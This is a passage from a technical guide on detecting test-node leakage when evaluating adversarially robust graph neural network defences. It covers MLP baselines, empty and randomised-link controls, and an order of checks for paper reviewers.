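| PubMed | Zhang and colleagues | 0.51 | −0.48 | 0.99 |
| PubMed | Chen and colleagues | 0.18 | −0.37 | 0.55 |

The second study found a similar result on Cora, but the two studies aren't fully independent because the second followed the first's protocol. On CiteSeer and PubMed, the MLP's gap was under 1 point in both studies, so a model's small gap on those graphs doesn't rule out leakage on Cora.

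Leakage is likely if the MLP matches the defence's accuracy under attack on seen papers and both do clearly worse on unseen ones. If the MLP does equally well on seen and unseen papers, it has learned something general about the texts.

The MLP's training method can cause a false alarm. Chen and colleagues compared four ways of training a distilled MLP with the same teacher, and the gaps on Cora ranged from 4.8 to 8.0 points. A match shows that the text was sufficient, but the defence may still have used the links. The control is therefore most useful alongside the attack on seen and unseen nodes.

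### All links removed or randomised

One control is to evaluate the finished model, without retraining, on a graph with no links and on one with random links. The random graph should keep each paper's number of links and change only which papers it links to. The baseline is an MLP with the same text features, trained only on the true labels. In Chen and colleagues' transductive tests, such an MLP scored 59.2% on Cora, 58.5% on CiteSeer and 68.4% on PubMed.

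The two versions test different things. With no links, only self-connections remain, so passing information along the graph changes nothing. For GPRGNN, every $H^{(k)}$ then equals $H^{(0)}$, and the output is

$$Z = \left(\sum_{k=0}^{K} \gamma_k\right) H^{(0)}.$$

On an empty graph, GPRGNN predicts the same classes as its inner MLP if its propagation weights add up to a positive number, even if it normally relies heavily on links. The test then shows what the MLP has learned. If the sum is negative, the order of the classes reverses, and accuracy may collapse for a reason unrelated to memory. Replacing the real links with random ones tests whether the full model can do without real links, because a model that relies on neighbours will receive mostly irrelevant information.

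If a defence still scores 80% on Cora with random links, its weights must contain far more information than an ordinary MLP learns from 140 labels. Pseudo-labels from the clean graph are a likely source. But much of this information may generalize to new papers, since distillation also improved Chen and colleagues' MLP by almost 14 points on unseen Cora papers.

Adversarial training can make a model ignore links even when there is no leak. Gosch and colleagues illustrated this on Karate Club, a small social network, where a GPRGNN trained without local budgets almost ignored the graph. They considered such a model very robust but not very useful as a GNN. To avoid mistaking this effect for leakage, the experimenter should score seen and unseen papers separately and treat only the extra accuracy on seen papers as possible leakage.

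### An order of work for reviewers

A reviewer who has only the paper should start by compiling the record of stages from the method section and appendices. If every stage excluded the test nodes, the strength of the attack is probably a more pressing concern than leakage. Otherwise, the reviewer can use the clean accuracy figures to add a row for the storing defence, then check whether the baselines had the same pseudo-labels. If the paper doesn't report an attack on seen and unseen nodes, that is the most useful experiment to request.

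If the code is available, the first check is to trace which feature and adjacency matrices each stage loads, since a script may pass the whole graph to a stage that the paper describes as inductive. If trained weights are available, the random-link test comes next because it requires no retraining. Training the MLP on pseudo-labels also takes little compute, but without a hidden half it can only show that memory is a possible explanation.

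A reviewer who can retrain should first run the attack on seen and unseen nodes, starting with five splits of Cora. If the interval is too wide to be useful, the reviewer should add more splits before running any other experiment. If there is a clear gap, turning self-training and adversarial training on and off separately can help find its source. The reviewer can then move on to CiteSeer and PubMed, using enough splits to detect an effect of a point or two.
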